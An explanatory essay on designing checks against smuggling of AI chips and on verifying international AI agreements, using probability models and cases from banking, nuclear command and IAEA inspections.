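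If software cleared orders first and an export clerk had to approve 500 of them a day, she would have less than a minute for each. To make a real decision, she would need time to read the documents behind the software's recommendation and an employer who let her overrule it. A record of 100,000 approvals in a row would suggest either that the software was extraordinarily good or that she was approving orders without reviewing them.

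A worker with no say in a decision can still tell others about it. Meta's technicians do not control the company's robots, but the public knows many details of its robot trials because current and former workers described them to a journalist.

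## How could checks be arranged so that one deceived person is not enough?

A smuggler who has deceived one person should still have to deceive a second who checks different evidence. Companies often add a second reviewer who reads the same documents as the first, which helps much less. Three simple models show how large the difference can be, using illustrative percentages because nobody has measured the true ones for AI chips.

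### Several checks in a row

Suppose a diverted shipment has to pass k people, each of whom catches it with probability c. If their mistakes are independent, so that one person's mistake does not make the next person's more likely, the shipment escapes with probability (1 − c)<sup>k</sup>. Three people who each catch half of all diverted shipments would together let 12.5 per cent through.

Real checkers seldom make independent mistakes. A compliance officer, a licensing officer and a freight clerk may all rely on the same statement about the buyer, which the smuggler wrote. Suppose that in 40 per cent of cases the false papers deceive everyone who reads them, and that the three checks work as before in the other 60 per cent. Then 47.5 per cent of diverted shipments get through, 40 per cent because of the false papers and 7.5 per cent because of ordinary mistakes.

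If the company hired seven more people to read the papers, just over 40 per cent of diverted shipments would still get through. It would do better to have one person telephone the electricity company instead. If she caught half of the diverted shipments, including half of those with excellent papers, about 24 per cent would get through.

### A customer who tries ten suppliers

A customer can also keep looking until a supplier makes a mistake. If m suppliers each independently refuse him with probability r, all of them refuse with probability r<sup>m</sup>. Ten suppliers that are each 90 per cent reliable will block him only 35 per cent of the time. Blocking him 90 per cent of the time would require each supplier to be about 99 per cent reliable.

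This assumes that he has time to try all ten and that a refusal has no consequences for him. If there were only two suppliers, each still 90 per cent reliable, both would refuse him 81 per cent of the time.

Banks have the same problem. Between 2007 and 2015, foreign customers moved about €200 billion, much of it suspicious, through the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank. The branch needed bigger banks to handle its dollar payments. JPMorgan stopped handling them in 2013, but Deutsche Bank continued until 2015.

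Relying on the same information weakens checks that come one after another, but it can help when a customer can try several suppliers. If all ten suppliers used the same accurate blacklist, they would all refuse a listed customer, who would gain nothing by trying the next one.

### Testing a random sample

An inspector can check a random sample of servers instead of opening every box. If a share q of a customer's servers is missing or fake and she picks n at random, she finds at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. When 5 per cent are missing or fake, 59 checks give her a 95 per cent chance, and it makes little difference whether the customer has 2,000 servers or 100,000. If only 1 per cent are, she needs 299 checks for the same chance.

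She also has to be able to tell a real server from a fake. If all the bad servers are fakes and she recognises only half of them, her chance of finding at least one in 59 checks falls from 95 to 78 per cent. The customer must not choose the sample or have time to move good servers into it.

### A second approver

The American military requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn keys at the same time, in locks too far apart for one person to reach both. This makes it very hard for a single officer to launch a missile, whatever his reason.

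The rule gives much less protection against a mistake that everyone shares. In August 2007 crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a bomber, believing that none carried a nuclear warhead, but six did. Several people who should have checked failed to, and the navigator looked only at the missiles under one wing, none of which was nuclear. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone noticed. Checking three of the 12 missiles at random would have given the navigator a 91 per cent chance of finding a nuclear one.

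Requiring a second officer to launch a missile does not protect against a bad order from the top. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. For the same reason, a second approver at a server maker should not report to the sales director whose orders she may have to refuse.

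A second approver will also hold up more honest orders. In the earlier example of 1,000 orders, a compliance officer caught eight of ten smuggling attempts but held about 50 honest orders. A second officer with the same record, working independently, would raise the expected catch to 9.6 attempts, but together they would hold about 97 honest orders. If both relied on the same false papers, the company might pay a second salary without catching any more attempts.

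### Inspectors whom the seller does not choose

An auditor who depends on a company for his next contract has a reason to find nothing wrong. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy at 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where owners normally hired and paid the people who measured their pollution. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much the random assignment contributed.

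Server makers could similarly pay into a fund that BIS or an industry body could use to send inspectors to the makers' customers. Honest customers would sometimes look guilty because servers break. If 1 per cent of a customer's servers are broken, an inspector who tests 59 has a 45 per cent chance of picking at least one that won't start. She should open that machine and inspect it before accusing anyone.

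The buyer shouldn't be able to veto an inspector either. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, needs a government's approval for each inspector it sends. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval for several inspectors. The agency's head said they were about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to the country.

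### Missing information, and time to find it

The rules have to specify what happens when a checker doesn't know enough to decide. If her silence counts as approval, smugglers benefit whenever she is overworked.

British banks work under a rule of this kind. A bank that suspects a payment involves the proceeds of crime can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to make it. If the agency does not reply within seven working days, the bank can treat the silence as consent. If the agency refuses, it normally gets another 31 days to investigate while the money stays where it is.

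An export rule could give compliance officers a similar period that no sales director may shorten. Unlike in that case, the order would stay on hold until the buyer answered. Like BIS's new remote-access rule, this would stop buyers who say nothing but not buyers who lie.

Honest buyers with slow or confidential paperwork would have to wait. If one in ten of the 990 honest buyers could not answer at once, 99 orders would be held. Investigating also takes staff time, though not much. An officer who spent two days on each of the 58 orders she held in the earlier example would need 116 working days, about half a year's work. She would also clear some honest buyers she might otherwise have refused. Chips usually arrive near the end of construction, so the wait need not delay a data centre if she starts when the customer places the order.

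### Records and warnings

A hold should leave a record that the officer's superiors can't erase. When an American bank reports a suspicious customer, the report goes to FinCEN at the Treasury, where the bank's managers can't delete it. A server maker could likewise report every hold to BIS or an independent director as soon as it begins, and require anyone who lifts it to sign and give a reason. A board member could still overrule the compliance team, but there would be a signed record of the decision.

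Warnings that stay inside a company are easier to ignore. Howard Wilkinson, a manager at Danske's Estonian branch, compared a customer's story with a source outside the bank, as a good checker should. The customer was moving large sums through the branch but had told the British company register that it was dormant. Wilkinson warned executives in Copenhagen in December 2013, but the branch continued its business with foreign customers until 2015.

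Reporting duties also fail if a company doesn't look for anything to report. Over six years, TD Bank left about 92 per cent of its transaction volume, worth $18.3 trillion, outside its automatic monitoring, partly to hold down costs. One criminal network moved more than $470 million through the bank and gave bank employees over $57,000 in gift cards. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024, and the penalties came to about $3 billion.

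Banks that do look for suspicious activity raise many false alarms. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious-activity reports. At the median bank, about 4 per cent of reports led to an inquiry from law enforcement, which would mean roughly one alert in 600 overall. The institute wants lighter rules, and its figures understate the reports' value because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. But banks still have reason to over-report, since they risk a penalty for failing to report and little for reporting too much. Server makers would probably over-report too.

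If suppliers automatically notified each other when they refused a customer, that customer would find it harder to shop around. Suppose a customer tries ten suppliers, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten refuse is 35 per cent. If a warning from the first supplier raises each of the others' chance of refusing to 99 per cent, the chance that all ten refuse rises to 82 per cent.

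Mistakes would spread just as quickly. British banks share warnings about suspected fraudsters through the Cifas database, where an entry can stay for six years. Unjustified entries have made it hard for some people to open accounts. A warning about a chip buyer should therefore include the evidence and expire unless BIS confirms it. The buyer also needs a chance to reply, although this could alert a real smuggler. American banks are not allowed to tell customers that they have reported them.

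| Design | Delay | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Second approver | Perhaps a day on every order | Honest orders held rise from about 50 to 97 per 1,000 |
| Inspector from a common fund | Days or weeks for each visit | Broken servers can look like fakes |
| Refusal when information is missing | Until the buyer answers | 99 honest orders, if one buyer in ten is slow |
| Record that superiors can't erase | Minutes | Few directly, but staff may hold more orders to protect themselves |
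| Notice to other suppliers | None for most customers | One mistake can shut a buyer out everywhere |
| Protected time to investigate | About a week for held orders | Fewer, because staff can clear honest buyers |

### What nuclear inspectors found and missed

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that the IAEA compares a government's own reports with what inspectors collect on site and with other information, such as news, scientific papers and tips from other countries. A government that lies therefore has to make its lie fit evidence it doesn't control.

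North Korea failed to deceive IAEA inspectors in 1992. It said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but the IAEA's analysis of samples from the site showed that it had separated plutonium several times. The inspectors had no power to act on what they knew. North Korea refused to let them visit two suspicious sites, expelled them in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon four years later.

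During the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear centre and accounted for the material Iraq had declared, but they missed a secret weapons programme run partly in other buildings at the same centre. The agency learned the programme's extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. It later gained wider rights to information and access in countries that agreed to give them.

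Krawec considers how 24 of the IAEA's tools might work for AI. A public database of news, patents and shipping data could start soon because it needs nobody's permission. A confidential list of all the hardware in each data centre, modelled on the agency's inventories, would be more useful to an inspector. But Krawec rates it as hardly feasible for now because no international body can demand one.

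### What would an AI agreement ask of inspectors?

No country has yet agreed to let foreign inspectors check its AI data centres, but researchers have worked out in some detail what inspectors might do. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and six include short-notice "challenge" inspections.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes having inspectors check randomly chosen AI chips. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a kind of fingerprint of the model the chip was training, and the owner would keep records of every large training run. Inspectors would check the chosen chips' serial numbers against their list, which would show that the owner hadn't secretly sold those chips. They would then look for physical tampering and compare the fingerprints with the owner's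 records.

The number of chips to inspect comes from the same formula as the 59 servers. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s uses about 3,800 of them for a month on a forbidden training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about half the usual estimate for GPT-4. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of those 3,800 will hold one by the end of the month. That is 3.6 per cent of the company's chips. For a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of these chips, inspectors must examine about 63 chips a month, or some 770 a year. A run the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, used about a thirtieth as many operations, and the same chance of catching one would take more than 24,000 inspections a year.

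Shavit assumed ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and inspectors who could each examine 1,000 a year. Catching runs of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would then take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a more recent count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips. If those were as fast as Shavit assumed, the number of inspectors would have to double, which is still small for an international agency. A more serious difficulty is that the fingerprint software would have to be installed and secure against government hackers, and many existing chips may lack the features it needs.

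Without such software, inspectors can count chips and read records, but the owner may have altered the records. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose inspecting data centres, chip factories and AI developers, and suggest how each inspection might be evaded. A data centre could hide machines or falsify its logs, and a developer could move forbidden work to an organisation not registered as an AI developer. They therefore want governments to compare inspection results with energy use, customs data and payments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now, but warns that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

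### Who would the inspectors work for?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, contains a two-person rule for rival governments. It would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> could begin only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, had approved them in writing. The treaty's technical staff could refuse a run solely because the developer had not given them enough access to its data. Anyone moving AI chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for permission.

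A company would find it hard to win over both inspectors, because they answer to governments that distrust each other. But either inspector could block a harmless project out of rivalry. They might also have a great deal to read, since many research groups have 16 H100s, which can perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that the body enforcing the agreement station full-time auditors inside the most important AI companies. This follows the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

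An inspector who lives beside a plant can still miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had been eating into the reactor's lid for years and had left a hole the size of a football. The commission's inspector general later found that officials had let the plant postpone a shutdown for safety checks, largely to limit the cost to its owner. They did so even though they worked for the government and the company did not pay them.

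### What would it ask of insiders?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Three use technology in or around the chips, and the other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence services. Employees may know things that an inspector could never find out. The human methods also need little new technology, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates both whistleblower programmes and interviews as feasible within a year.

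Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, employers would regularly send relevant staff to a nearby office that the inspectors had secured. All visits would last the same length of time, so that a whistleblower wouldn't stand out. Each employee could read what the company had declared about her work, on a screen that neither the company's nor the inspectors' representative could see, and say whether it was true. She might expose a false declaration without knowing that anyone had broken the agreement.

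OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors. If all of them knew about a violation, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one would do so. If the company confined the secret to 20 people, that chance would fall to 18 per cent. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. A government could choose loyal staff and watch them, or deceive most of them at once with a cover story. If AI did more of the research, fewer people would know enough to report a violation.

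Scher proposes that companies periodically submit signed statements from five or more employees in different divisions that no forbidden research is under way. An employee who suspected something would have to lie in writing or refuse to sign, and a refusal would alert the inspectors. The scheme would work best if the inspectors picked the signatories, since a company could easily find five people who knew nothing about any forbidden research.

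### Chips that nobody has declared

Random samples and resident auditors work only at sites the inspectors know about. Early nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied entirely on tools such as satellites and radar for verification, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Missile silos are easy to see from above, but a small data centre looks much like any other building.

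Koopmanschap and Barten think an agreement would break down here first. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. But the draft treaty would require countries to declare any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Epoch AI, which maps data centres from public sources, had located the buildings housing only 15 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips, although it looked only for large sites and could trace most chips to an owner. Some research needs hardly any chips. Scher cites an estimate that developers created about half of the new techniques in two leading models with less computing power than a single server of eight H100s.

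The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member country demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, and the other country may not refuse. No country has used this right since the treaty took effect in 1997. One likely reason is that a government whose demand turns up nothing would look foolish and invite a similar demand in return. An AI agreement with the same right would need someone to supply evidence good enough for a government to take that risk.

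Baker and colleagues list people who might have evidence of a hidden data centre, including construction and maintenance workers, security guards, suppliers of chips and electricity, and finance and purchasing staff. Most of them would not know what the chips were for, but they could still help an inspector. For example, an electrician who had wired five megawatts into a supposed furniture warehouse could tell the inspector where to look.
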